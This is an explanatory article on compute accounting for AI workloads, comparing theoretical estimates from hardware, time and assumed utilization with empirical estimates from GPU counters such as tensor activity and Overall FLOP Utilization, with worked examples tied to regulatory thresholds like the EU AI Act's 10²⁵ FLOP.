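# Theoretical and Empirical Compute: Two Ways to Estimate How Much Computation an AI Workload Uses

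## What compute accounting is and what it counts

Compute accounting means estimating how many arithmetic operations a customer, or a single computing task, has used on a given set of computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for AI workloads and divided the estimates into two kinds. Theoretical compute is based on which hardware a company provided and for how long. Empirical compute is based on measurements of the hardware while it ran. AI chips rarely run near their rated speed, so a theoretical figure that assumes full speed can be two or three times the empirical one for the same machines over the same period.

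Outsiders want such figures mainly because the amount of computation used to train a model is a rough proxy for what the model can do. The *Issue Brief* on training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts this use until better measures mature. Some laws rely on the same proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, as the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains.

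### Operations, hardware and speed

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. (Floating point is the usual way computers store numbers with a fractional part.) FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Notation varies between papers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by NVIDIA's Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), uses "FLOPs" for the count, which is easy to misread as a rate, and Heim and colleagues use OP and OP/s.

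Counting operations requires a convention because chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one instruction. The research group Epoch AI counts that instruction as two FLOP because chip makers state their speeds that way. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software tools count it as one. Mixing the conventions makes a total wrong by a factor of two.

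Large AI calculations run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs built to multiply large grids of numbers (matrices) quickly. A server holds several accelerators, along with general-purpose processors, storage and network connections. Engineers call a server a node when they treat it as one unit of a larger system, and many nodes joined by a fast network form a cluster. The compute provider is whoever runs this hardware. It may be a cloud company with outside customers or an AI developer with its own data center. Heim and colleagues include such developers so that they cannot escape oversight by calling their usage internal.

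A workload is one computational task on that hardware, such as training a model. During training, the cluster runs data forward through the model, compares the output with the target, then works backward to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference, which means using the finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it during inference.

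Each accelerator has a peak throughput, the highest FLOP/s it can reach. For NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, Pedersen and colleagues derive the figure from the chip's design. The H100 has 132 processing blocks, each block can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the relevant circuits run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s

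At that speed, one chip would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Peak throughput also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. The same H100 peaks at 1,978 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice the 16-bit rate, so a peak figure is incomplete without its number format.

Utilization is the share of peak throughput that the hardware achieves over a period. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because few tasks divide evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI's database documentation, *Estimation*, puts typical utilization for large distributed training runs at 30–50%. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of about 20% for training on a group of NVIDIA's large clusters over two weeks. Across all kinds of workload, utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International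 Agreements on AI* (2025). This spread is the main reason why hardware and time alone give only a loose estimate of the work done.

### Theoretical and empirical compute

Heim and colleagues asked how compute providers could help governments oversee the largest AI models without reading customers' code or data. They concluded that providers already hold enough non-confidential information to identify a workload's type and determine how much computation it consumed. They call the second task compute accounting and propose two ways of doing it.

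In the theoretical approach, the provider multiplies an assumed throughput for the hardware by the time the hardware was in use. It already has the necessary records because it needs them for billing. In the empirical approach, the provider starts from observed chip counters, power draw, or data traffic. In the paper's example, the provider collects the utilization and running time of the processor cores in every accelerator involved and multiplies these by each core's peak capacity.

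Theoretical and empirical estimates both use time, and both can use peak throughput. In the paper's example, the difference is where the utilization figure comes from. A provider that replaces an assumed 40% with a logged 27% has moved from theoretical to empirical compute without changing anything else in the calculation. Power and traffic readings are less direct, because the provider must first work out how they relate to operations on the hardware being used. Measurements may exist for only some of the chips or some of the hours, and the share measured is called coverage.

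Heim and colleagues describe theoretical compute as useful mainly for setting an upper limit on a customer's total compute, but they also let the provider multiply by an assumed average utilization. The result is an upper limit only if the calculation assumes 100% utilization. If the provider assumes 40% and the customer's engineers achieve 50%, the estimate is too low.

Other writers use "compute accounting" differently. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses it to mean standardized bookkeeping, comparable to the accounting rules that let investors compare companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers rules for which project costs and computation a developer should count and report. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the term covers a further step, in which an inspector checks that declared workloads add up to nearly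 all the AI computation that took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adopts that meaning and applies it to a developer who wants to prove that it has not trained a model above some size. The developer would show that none of its workloads contributed to such a run and that together they use up the capacity of its data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as showing that too few unexplained operations remain to carry out a violation. An estimate of the kind Heim and colleagues describe could supply the total for this check, but the check also needs trustworthy declarations, which hardware records do not provide.

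### A customer's budget and a single workload

A cluster's computing power and the length of a customer's access to it determine how much computation the customer has available, which Heim and colleagues call the compute budget. They describe theoretical and empirical compute as two ways to estimate this budget. That description is slightly imprecise, because measurements of running hardware show how much computation the customer used, not how much was available.

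The customer decides how to use the rented compute, and the paper illustrates the choice with three uses of the same set of accelerators: a single training run, several smaller training runs, or the deployment of a finished model. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. Training one model on all the chips at 40% utilization gives that model about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training ten models side by side on 100 chips each, at the same utilization, gives each model about 10²³ FLOP. If the chips spend the month answering users' requests, no model receives any training. The billing records are identical in all three cases, and even a perfect count of the chips' total operations would not distinguish the first two.

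A customer's total computation is an upper bound on what any single workload on those chips used, even if the provider does not know what the customer was running. The bound does not hold if part of the workload ran elsewhere. A developer could train a model partly with one provider and then continue with another, and each provider would see a total below the applicable threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that uses computation at the speed of a very large training run stands out even if it leaves before its total becomes large.

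To get from the customer's total to one workload, the provider has to decide which part of the total belongs to it. This attribution usually depends on a separate technique that Heim and colleagues call workload classification, which establishes what kind of computation took place, whereas accounting estimates how much. They classify workloads by stage of a model's life, from design experiments through training on a large dataset and later refinement on a smaller one to deployment. They expected a frontier-scale training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, whereas inference tends to fluctuate. They also expected such a training run to show regular patterns of communication between nodes and little traffic to the outside world.

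Classification is less settled than compute accounting. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs, but caution that researchers had mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their workloads. Compute accounting can proceed without classification, but it then yields only the customer's total. That total can help with classification, since a small total rules out a large training run.

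### Two meanings of "theoretical" and a third kind of estimate

Heim and colleagues use "theoretical" to mean derived from the hardware provided, but much of computer science uses it to mean derived from the mathematics of the task, which confuses anyone who reads beyond their work.

Pedersen and colleagues use "theoretical" in the second sense when they give the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply two matrices. If the first matrix has M rows and K columns and the second has K rows and N columns, the result has M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and about K additions, so the whole product takes about 2MNK operations. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that comes to about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, regardless of which chip is used or how long it takes. Within a few pages, they also use the word in the first sense, when they refer to a chip's "theoretical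 peak". *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small accelerators, uses the clearer terms "analytical" for the count from the network's design and "empirically measured" for the count from chip counters.

The confusion matters because the two "theoretical" figures err in opposite directions. The hardware ceiling normally exceeds the number of operations the chips performed, because chips run below peak much of the time. The mathematical count is normally somewhat lower than that number, because chips also perform operations the mathematics does not require. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, chips multiplying large matrices of convenient sizes performed on average 2–3% more operations than the mathematical count of 2MNK, because the software pads each matrix with zeros to fit blocks of fixed size.

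The mathematical approach can estimate a whole model's compute from its architecture. For many large language models, training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the sum of two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Developers usually report their efficiency as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is this kind of count divided by the number of operations the hardware could have done at peak speed in the time training took.

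| Estimate | Input | Who holds the input | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical compute | Accelerators provided, their peak throughput, time available, sometimes an assumed utilization | Compute provider, from billing records and chip specifications | A ceiling on the customer's total, or a likely value below it |
| Empirical compute | Chip counters, power draw or data traffic | Compute provider, where it can take the measurements | An estimate of what the hardware did, for any purpose |
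| Architecture-based count | Model design and amount of data processed | Developer | The operations that one workload's mathematics requires |

Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based count when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually involves guessing the utilization. The Frontier Model Forum also calls the architecture-based count the more precise method. The count starts from one particular workload, so it also avoids the problem of attribution. But an independent cloud company normally cannot inspect its customers' code and data, so it needs their help to produce the count. The formula can also be wrong for the model in question. Pedersen and colleagues traced two large disagreements with their chip measurements to training software that had miscounted the operations of unusual designs. Developers also don't always keep the count. When the same team reviewed NVIDIA's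 clusters, the figures needed for MFU were reported for only about a fifth of workloads.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw a different distinction, between an architecture-based and a hardware-based approach. Under the hardware-based approach, developers may use either the utilization they achieved or the utilization they expect. This category therefore includes both theoretical and empirical compute, so a figure labeled "hardware-based" may or may not come from measuring the hardware.

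## Theoretical compute: estimating from the hardware provided

A theoretical estimate is the product of four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Theoretical compute is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the amount of computation in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, L is the time the customer had them in seconds, H is the peak throughput of one accelerator in FLOP/s, and U is the utilization, a fraction between 0 and 1. Setting U to 1 gives the most computation the hardware could have done. Leaving out L gives the rate of computation instead of the total. The European Commission's guidelines give developers the same formula for estimating their own training compute.

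These quantities often change during a rental. The provider then divides the time into periods in which they stay roughly constant and adds up the results:

C = N₁L₁H₁U₁ + N₂L₂H₂U₂ + …

If a workload uses different chips at the same time, the provider can average their peaks, weighted by the number of each. For example, an A100 (the predecessor to the H100 among NVIDIA's data center chips) peaks at 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an H100 at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so a group of 3,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s has an average peak of about 481 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip.

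Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, used such a sum to show that their Italian language model fell below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Pretraining, the long first phase on a large dataset, took about 235,000 GPU-hours on A100s at an average utilization of 21%:

235,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

Training on longer texts added 2,000 GPU-hours at 14% utilization, a phase on carefully selected data added 12,000 at 8%, and the final refinement added 4,000 at varying rates. The total was 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of the ceiling. Calculating each phase separately matters here because the 8% phase took 5% of the GPU-hours but performed only 2% of the operations. The team knew its utilization from its own monitoring, but a provider with only billing records would have had to assume it.

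### Counting chips and hours

The provider takes N and L from its node assignments, the records of which servers each customer had and when. Heim and colleagues distinguish between on-demand nodes, which providers bill in units of seconds to hours, and reserved nodes, billed in units of days to months. An on-demand record closely follows the time a customer kept a machine. A reservation continues even when the machine is idle, so L includes setup, repairs and unused nights. The result is still a valid upper bound, but a realistic estimate needs a lower U.

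Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing records. Customers could more easily distort readings of power draw or chip activity by changing a workload, though this would probably slow it down. Outsiders have less insight into the billing records because no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates hardware and bills for it.

Two other kinds of record help the provider judge which chips could have worked on the same task. The first is the network topology, which shows which nodes can exchange data. If a customer rents two groups of 5,000 chips with no connection between them, the provider can base its ceiling for any single training run on 5,000 chips instead of 10,000. The second is the provider's metering of data entering and leaving a cluster. The volume and timing of this traffic can show that machines elsewhere took part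 in the workload, which would mean the provider's N is too small.

Even accurate records can overstate the chip time that went into a particular run. The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips over 21.9 days, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares, which ran less important work in the meantime. It also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. A provider that counted whole racks for the whole period would get the right total for the customer, but that total would be 22% more than the chip time available for the Beam run.

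Peak chip counts can mislead in a similar way. Ciarfaglia and colleagues' pretraining run lasted about 23 days and used up to 512 chips. Multiplying these gives about 283,000 GPU-hours, 20% more than the team reported, presumably because the run did not use all 512 chips the whole time.

### Finding the peak throughput

The calculation that gives the H100's peak (processing blocks × operations per clock cycle × highest clock speed) works for other chips too, but the clock speed needs care. Pedersen and colleagues point out that most of the H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but the circuits that multiply matrices in 16-bit and 8-bit formats stop at 1,830 MHz. Using the higher speed would make the peak 8% too high. For the newer GB200, NVIDIA has not published a separate speed for the matrix circuits. Pedersen and colleagues therefore used the general maximum of 2,062 MHz:

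148 × 8,192 × 2,062 × 10⁶ ≈ 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s

The result matches NVIDIA's published 16-bit figure.

The number format also affects peak performance differently on different chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the peak of an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, doubles from BF16 (the 16-bit format common in training) to the 8-bit FP8, and doubles again to the 4-bit FP4. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that the GB300's peak triples from FP8 to FP4. The provider therefore has to look up the figure for the exact chip and format.

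NVIDIA's datasheets also often list a second, higher figure that assumes sparsity, meaning that half of the model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern. The chip can skip multiplications by zero, but the higher figure includes the skipped operations. The A100's datasheet lists both 312 × 10¹² and 624 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk on the larger figure. Epoch AI considers the figures with an asterisk relevant only to inference. Training normally uses dense matrices, which lack this pattern of zeros, so the lower figure applies.

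A provider that uses the sparse peak needlessly doubles the upper bound. The error is more serious when the estimate assumes a utilization rate. Developers almost always report utilization as a share of the dense peak, so multiplying a reported 40% by the sparse peak gives twice the true amount. The mistake is also hard to spot because the H100's sparse 16-bit figure is practically identical to its dense FP8 figure.

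### When the estimate is an upper limit

Theoretical compute gives an upper limit, as Heim and colleagues want, only if U is 1, the records include all of the customer's chips, and H is a speed the chips cannot exceed.

Some chips exceed their stated peak. In tests in *LLMQ* (2025), a project for training language models on consumer graphics cards, an RTX 5060 Ti reached up to 108% of its official peak on a large matrix multiplication, and an RTX 4090 reached about 103%. This is probably because consumer cards can run faster than their specified clock speed. The L40S, a data center card, reached only about three-quarters of its advertised peak in the same test. A provider can run a similar test on its own hardware before relying on a datasheet.

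Large data center chips tend to fall short of their official peak throughput under heavy load. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit matrix multiplication continuously on an H100 and recorded an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to limit its power draw and temperature. At that speed, its maximum throughput is about 731 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 74% of the official peak. The official peak is therefore a safe upper bound for such a chip, but it is well above what any customer doing this kind of work could reach.

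The number format is a more serious problem, because the customer chooses it and the billing records do not show it. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format and processed 37,200 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 18,800 in BF16. The 4-bit run had a utilization of 86% when measured against the BF16 peak. A slightly more efficient run could pass 100%, and a ceiling based on the BF16 peak would then be too low. Large developers already train this way. NVIDIA, for example, pretrained Nemotron 3 models in its own 4-bit format on up to 25 trillion tokens.

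A provider that does not know the format can still guarantee an upper limit by using the peak of the fastest format the chip supports. The price is a very loose limit, as Beam's pretraining illustrates. Reflection trained mainly in BF16 and uses a peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, which puts the ceiling at:

6,144 × 21.9 × 86,400 × 2,250 × 10¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If FP8 doubles the BF16 peak and FP4 triples the FP8 peak, the FP4 ceiling for the same rental is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The architecture-based count for Beam, from 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The BF16 ceiling is about 8 times that count, and the FP4 ceiling is 47 times it.

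If the provider assumes a utilization below 1, its estimate is a best guess rather than an upper limit, and a skilled customer can exceed it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a utilization of about 43% for the smaller of its two main models. A provider that had assumed 30% would have underestimated that run's compute by almost a third. The provider can give both the upper limit and the best guess, but it has to label them, because a regulator who mistakes the best guess for the upper limit may wrongly conclude that a customer stayed below a threshold.

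### A worked example: 60,000 H100s for 90 days

Heim and colleagues apply the method to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which comes from a US executive order of 2023 that has since lost its force. They estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, assuming a utilization of 34%. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the BF16 ceiling is:

60,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

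At 34% utilization, the estimate is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold. Roughly 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in 90 days, or all 60,000 in 57 days. Heim and colleagues do not state which peak they used. Their figures are consistent if each chip peaks at about 630 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but that is more than a third below the H100's BF16 peak. With the correct peak, 60,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at about 22% utilization.

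The following table shows how much the compute estimate depends on the assumed chip speed. The last row uses the speed measured in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) for training DeepSeek-V3 in FP8.

| Assumption for each H100 | Speed (10¹² FLOP/s) | 60,000 chips for 90 days (FLOP) | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, ceiling | 989 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
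| BF16 at 34% | 336 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 38,000 |
| BF16 at 20% | 198 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 65,000 |
| FP8, ceiling | 1,978 | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 6,500 |
| FP8 at 34% | 673 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 19,000 |
| FP8, measured | 368 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 35,000 |

The measured speed suggests that switching to FP8 reduces the number of chips a customer needs by much less than the half that peak speeds imply. The H100s ran at 368 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 19% of their FP8 peak and 37% of their BF16 peak. Faster arithmetic does not speed up the memory or the network, so the chips spend a larger share of their time waiting. A provider that switches to the FP8 peak should therefore also lower the utilization, U. If it keeps a figure typical of BF16 training, it will overestimate the compute used by an FP8 run like this one by a factor of almost two.

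The measurement came from 1,024 chips under favorable conditions. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many parts, called experts, for each token. The test software forced tokens to be spread evenly among the experts, which real training does not guarantee. A run on tens of thousands of chips would probably be slower per chip.

### Choosing a utilization figure

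In 2022, Epoch AI recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks, based on reported figures such as 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. It expected lower utilization for large models because they have to move more data between chips. Heim and colleagues' 34% is in the same range, as is the 38–43% that Meta reached in 2024 with Llama 3.1 on H100s, cited in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

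More recent figures from ordinary operation are lower. NVIDIA's clusters averaged about 20%, far below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues regard as healthy, though data were missing for most workloads. A separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s averaged 25%. Job size was a poor predictor of efficiency, with 49 jobs on 1,024 chips averaging 35% and nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaging 14%.

Published training reports vary just as much. The table below includes the runs already discussed and *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project that trained small existing models further on Turkish legal texts. All percentages are shares of the 16-bit peak.

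| Report | Model and hardware | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Dense models with 7 and 32 billion parameters | 43% and 41% |
| *Mecellem Models* | Dense models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, H100 | 19–21% (medians) |
| Ciarfaglia and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts, 3 of 16 billion parameters active, A100 | 21% in pretraining, 8–14% in the next two phases |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3, mixture-of-experts, H100 with FP8 | 37% |
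| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Mixture-of-experts, 23 of 501 billion parameters active, GB300 | 21% in steady pretraining, 8–14% in the next phase |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by using only a minority of its parameters for each token, but its chips do less arithmetic for the data they load and have to send tokens back and forth between experts. This helps to explain the low figures for Beam and the Italian model. The dense models in *Mecellem Models* also stayed near 20%, perhaps because they were too small to keep hundreds of chips busy between exchanges of data.

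Utilization also fell in both projects when training moved to longer texts. Part of Beam's drop may come from Reflection's formula, which leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. These operations made up only about 2% of the total in pretraining, but they grow with the length of the text.

A reported utilization often covers only the hours when training was running smoothly, whereas a provider's L covers the whole rental. Beam's chips reached 21% utilization in steady operation, but they needed time to regain full speed after each restart, which lowered the average over all training steps to 18%. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, typically losing about an hour in total to each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to restarts, other uses of the cluster, and work lost when the team had to return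 to an earlier saved state. Dividing the architecture-based count by the ceiling for the full period gives an overall utilization of about 13%.

A provider that applied the published 21% to the full rental would therefore estimate 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 64% more than the architecture-based count. If it assumed 40%, it would estimate just over 10²⁵ FLOP, and pretraining alone would appear to cross the AI Act's threshold, although the architecture-based count is only a third of that. The right percentage can also change during a run. After Reflection fixed several infrastructure problems, the productive share of the time rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps.

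For pretraining, the figures above range from Beam's 13% of the full rental to 43% for the smaller Olmo 3 model. A provider that knows nothing about the customer's model could assume about 24% of the BF16 peak and be within a factor of two of every pretraining run in the table. Hu's 4-bit run, at 86%, would still be more than three times that estimate.

How much an error matters depends on how the provider uses the figure. Heim and colleagues expect that few customers of any one provider will have enough theoretical compute to train a frontier model, and they see the figure as a way to identify them. The ceiling is better for that purpose because it is unlikely to miss anyone, and the provider can rule out wrongly included customers by looking more closely. A provider that reports how much compute a particular customer used needs a realistic U and has to state the range of values it considered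 plausible.

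## Empirical compute: measuring what the hardware does

An empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilization with readings from the running hardware. The most direct readings come from performance counters, circuits in data center GPUs that record how many clock cycles each part of the chip spends working. On NVIDIA's chips, the monitoring software Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads these counters once a second by default and up to ten times a second on request. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for this function, the readings are averages over an interval and do not identify the program or instruction behind them. Collecting them has little effect on performance, so a provider can do it for a whole rental.

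### Tensor cores

A GPU has two main kinds of circuit for floating-point arithmetic. CUDA cores are general-purpose and work on individual numbers. Tensor cores only multiply two small blocks of numbers from larger matrices and add the result to a third block. NVIDIA introduced them with the V100, the predecessor of the A100. One tensor instruction on a V100 multiplies two blocks of 16 × 16 numbers, which takes 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 operations.

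This makes tensor cores much faster than CUDA cores. On an H100, they perform 16 times as many operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers as the CUDA cores do on 32-bit numbers. The gap has grown with each generation of chips.

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which runs on the tensor cores. Pedersen and colleagues cite a share of 99.8% for one layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models. CUDA cores handle the rest, such as rescaling numbers between multiplications. A provider that monitors only the tensor cores therefore misses very little of an AI workload's arithmetic. It would miss most of the arithmetic in a scientific simulation that runs on the CUDA cores, but that matters little if the aim is to measure AI compute.

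### Overall FLOP Utilization

Pedersen and colleagues convert the counter readings into a figure they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). The starting point is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the chip executes tensor instructions:

tensor activity = cycles with tensor instructions ÷ all cycles

If the tensor cores do a full cycle's work whenever they are active, this share equals the operations performed per cycle divided by the maximum the chip could perform per cycle. This holds however the activity is spread over the chip. A reading of 20% means the same number of operations whether a fifth of the processing blocks worked all the time or all of them worked a fifth of the time.

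Peak throughput, however, is a rate per second at the chip's highest clock speed. A chip that slows down under heavy load does the same work per cycle but completes fewer cycles per second. Pedersen and colleagues therefore multiply by the ratio of the two speeds:

OFU = tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Suppose an H100 shows a tensor activity of 50% while its matrix circuits run at 1,352 MHz instead of their maximum of 1,830 MHz:

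OFU = 0.50 × (1,352 ÷ 1,830) ≈ 0.37

With a BF16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the chip performs about 365 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A provider that ignored the clock speed and used the 50% directly would overestimate the work by 35%.

To estimate a customer's total, the provider calculates this product for each chip and each interval between readings, then adds up the results:

C = sum of (OFU × peak throughput × length of interval)

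The calculation can be simpler. Peak throughput is the number of operations per cycle multiplied by the maximum clock speed, so the clock speeds cancel out, leaving the number of active tensor cycles multiplied by the operations per active cycle. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalogue of everything DCGM can report, includes a running total of active tensor cycles. Where a chip supports this counter, a provider could read it at the start and end of a rental and take the difference, without recording the clock speed. According to the catalogue, not every chip supports every entry.

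An example in NVIDIA's manual shows why tensor activity alone is not enough. A test program kept an A100's tensor cores as busy as it could for ten seconds. The counter showed about 93% tensor activity, but the program achieved about 253 × 10¹² FLOP/s, only 81% of the chip's 16-bit peak. A clock speed about 13% below the maximum would explain the difference.

### Why "GPU utilization" is a weaker figure

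Many monitoring tools, including nvidia-smi, the standard command for checking on an NVIDIA chip, display a percentage labeled "GPU utilization". Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the manual for a system that monitors GPU servers, defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was executing. The figure therefore measures how often the chip was running something, but not how much of the chip was working or whether the work was arithmetic. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, a guide for users of a research cluster, warns that the percentage can stay high during overhead, such as when chips synchronize with one another.

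Another counter, SM activity, is somewhat stricter. It measures the share of time in which a streaming multiprocessor (SM), NVIDIA's name for a processing block, has at least one group of threads to run, averaged over all the SMs. If a kernel occupies a fifth of the SMs for the whole period, GPU utilization is 100% but SM activity is 20%. SM activity still includes time that threads spend waiting for data from memory. NVIDIA considers a value of at least 80% necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the chip.

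Multiplying peak throughput by GPU utilization can therefore produce a figure close to the ceiling even when the tensor cores are mostly idle. This mistake is easy to make because the basic empirical method also uses the term "utilization", and the counters have similar names. Even specialists can misjudge how the readings relate. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) initially assumed that SM utilization could never exceed GPU utilization, but their measurements showed that it could. After rechecking the definitions, they noted that the number of cycles depends on the clock frequency, so a share of cycles is not directly comparable to a share of time.

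A case from Pedersen and colleagues shows how much a tensor-based reading can change an estimate. A research team training a model for robots on 256 H100s found that OFU was lower than expected. A debugging option left on in the shared code made the servers run extra checks on their general-purpose processors whenever the GPUs exchanged data, so the tensor cores sat idle for most of each training step. When the team removed the option, OFU rose to 2.5 times its earlier level. A theoretical estimate that assumed a fixed utilization would have been the same before and after.

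### Tests on known matrix products

To test OFU's accuracy, Pedersen and colleagues ran single matrix multiplications whose exact operation counts they knew. They chose 500 random combinations of matrix dimensions for each chip and number format. On the H100, they tested FP16 (a 16-bit format as fast as BF16), FP8, and TF32, which runs at half the speed of FP16. On the GB200, they added NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Each multiplication ran repeatedly for five minutes while a profiler, a tool for analyzing a program's performance, read the counters 10,000 times a second.

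The true utilization was the operations per second that the mathematics required, divided by the peak for that format. OFU was usually one or two percentage points too high, mainly because the counters include work on the zeros that pad each matrix. For example, with blocks of 256 rows, a matrix of 4,100 rows needs 17 blocks, so it takes as much work as one of 4,352 rows, about 6% more than the mathematics requires.

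Padding matters less for large matrices, because the incomplete blocks make up a smaller share of the whole. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows and columns, which are rare in training large models, the extra work can exceed 50%. For matrices of arbitrary dimensions with at least 4,096 rows and columns, the extra work averaged around 5% and reached about 12%.

To correct for padding, the team then measured how many operations the chip performed in each multiplication and multiplied OFU by the ratio of required to performed operations. The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points and the share of tests with an error of at most two points.

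| Chip and format | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected | Within 2 points, uncorrected | Within 2 points, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 64% | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 44% | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 73% | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 86% | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 65% | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 96% | 100% |
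| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 87% | 95% |

On the H100, the correction removed almost all the error. On the GB200, it removed the largest errors but left the average error mostly unchanged, because the corrected figures were about one point too low. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that reading the counters so often caused this.

A provider cannot normally make the correction, since it requires a separate profiling run of the same multiplication, so the uncorrected columns are the relevant ones for compute accounting. At a true utilization of 50%, an error of 1.9 points would change the estimated number of operations by about 4%, far less than the uncertainty from assuming a utilization. However, the tests covered only continuous matrix multiplication. In 608 real training jobs, OFU matched the developers' own figures less closely, partly because some of those figures were wrong.

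### Sampling errors and gaps

Of the two readings behind OFU, clock speed is the less reliable. The chip averages tensor activity over the whole interval but reports clock speed at a single instant. In the H100 test where clock speed averaged 1,352 MHz, it fluctuated between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, so a single reading could be up to 15% off.

The errors largely cancel out over many readings. Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 3,000 seconds, recorded both values every second, and calculated what OFU would have been with less frequent readings. OFU was around 55%, and with one reading every 30 seconds, or about 100 in total, the result stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the full record in 95% of cases. They advise against longer intervals because the tensor counter averages over at most 30 seconds. For a rental of days or weeks, noise in the clock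 speed is negligible.

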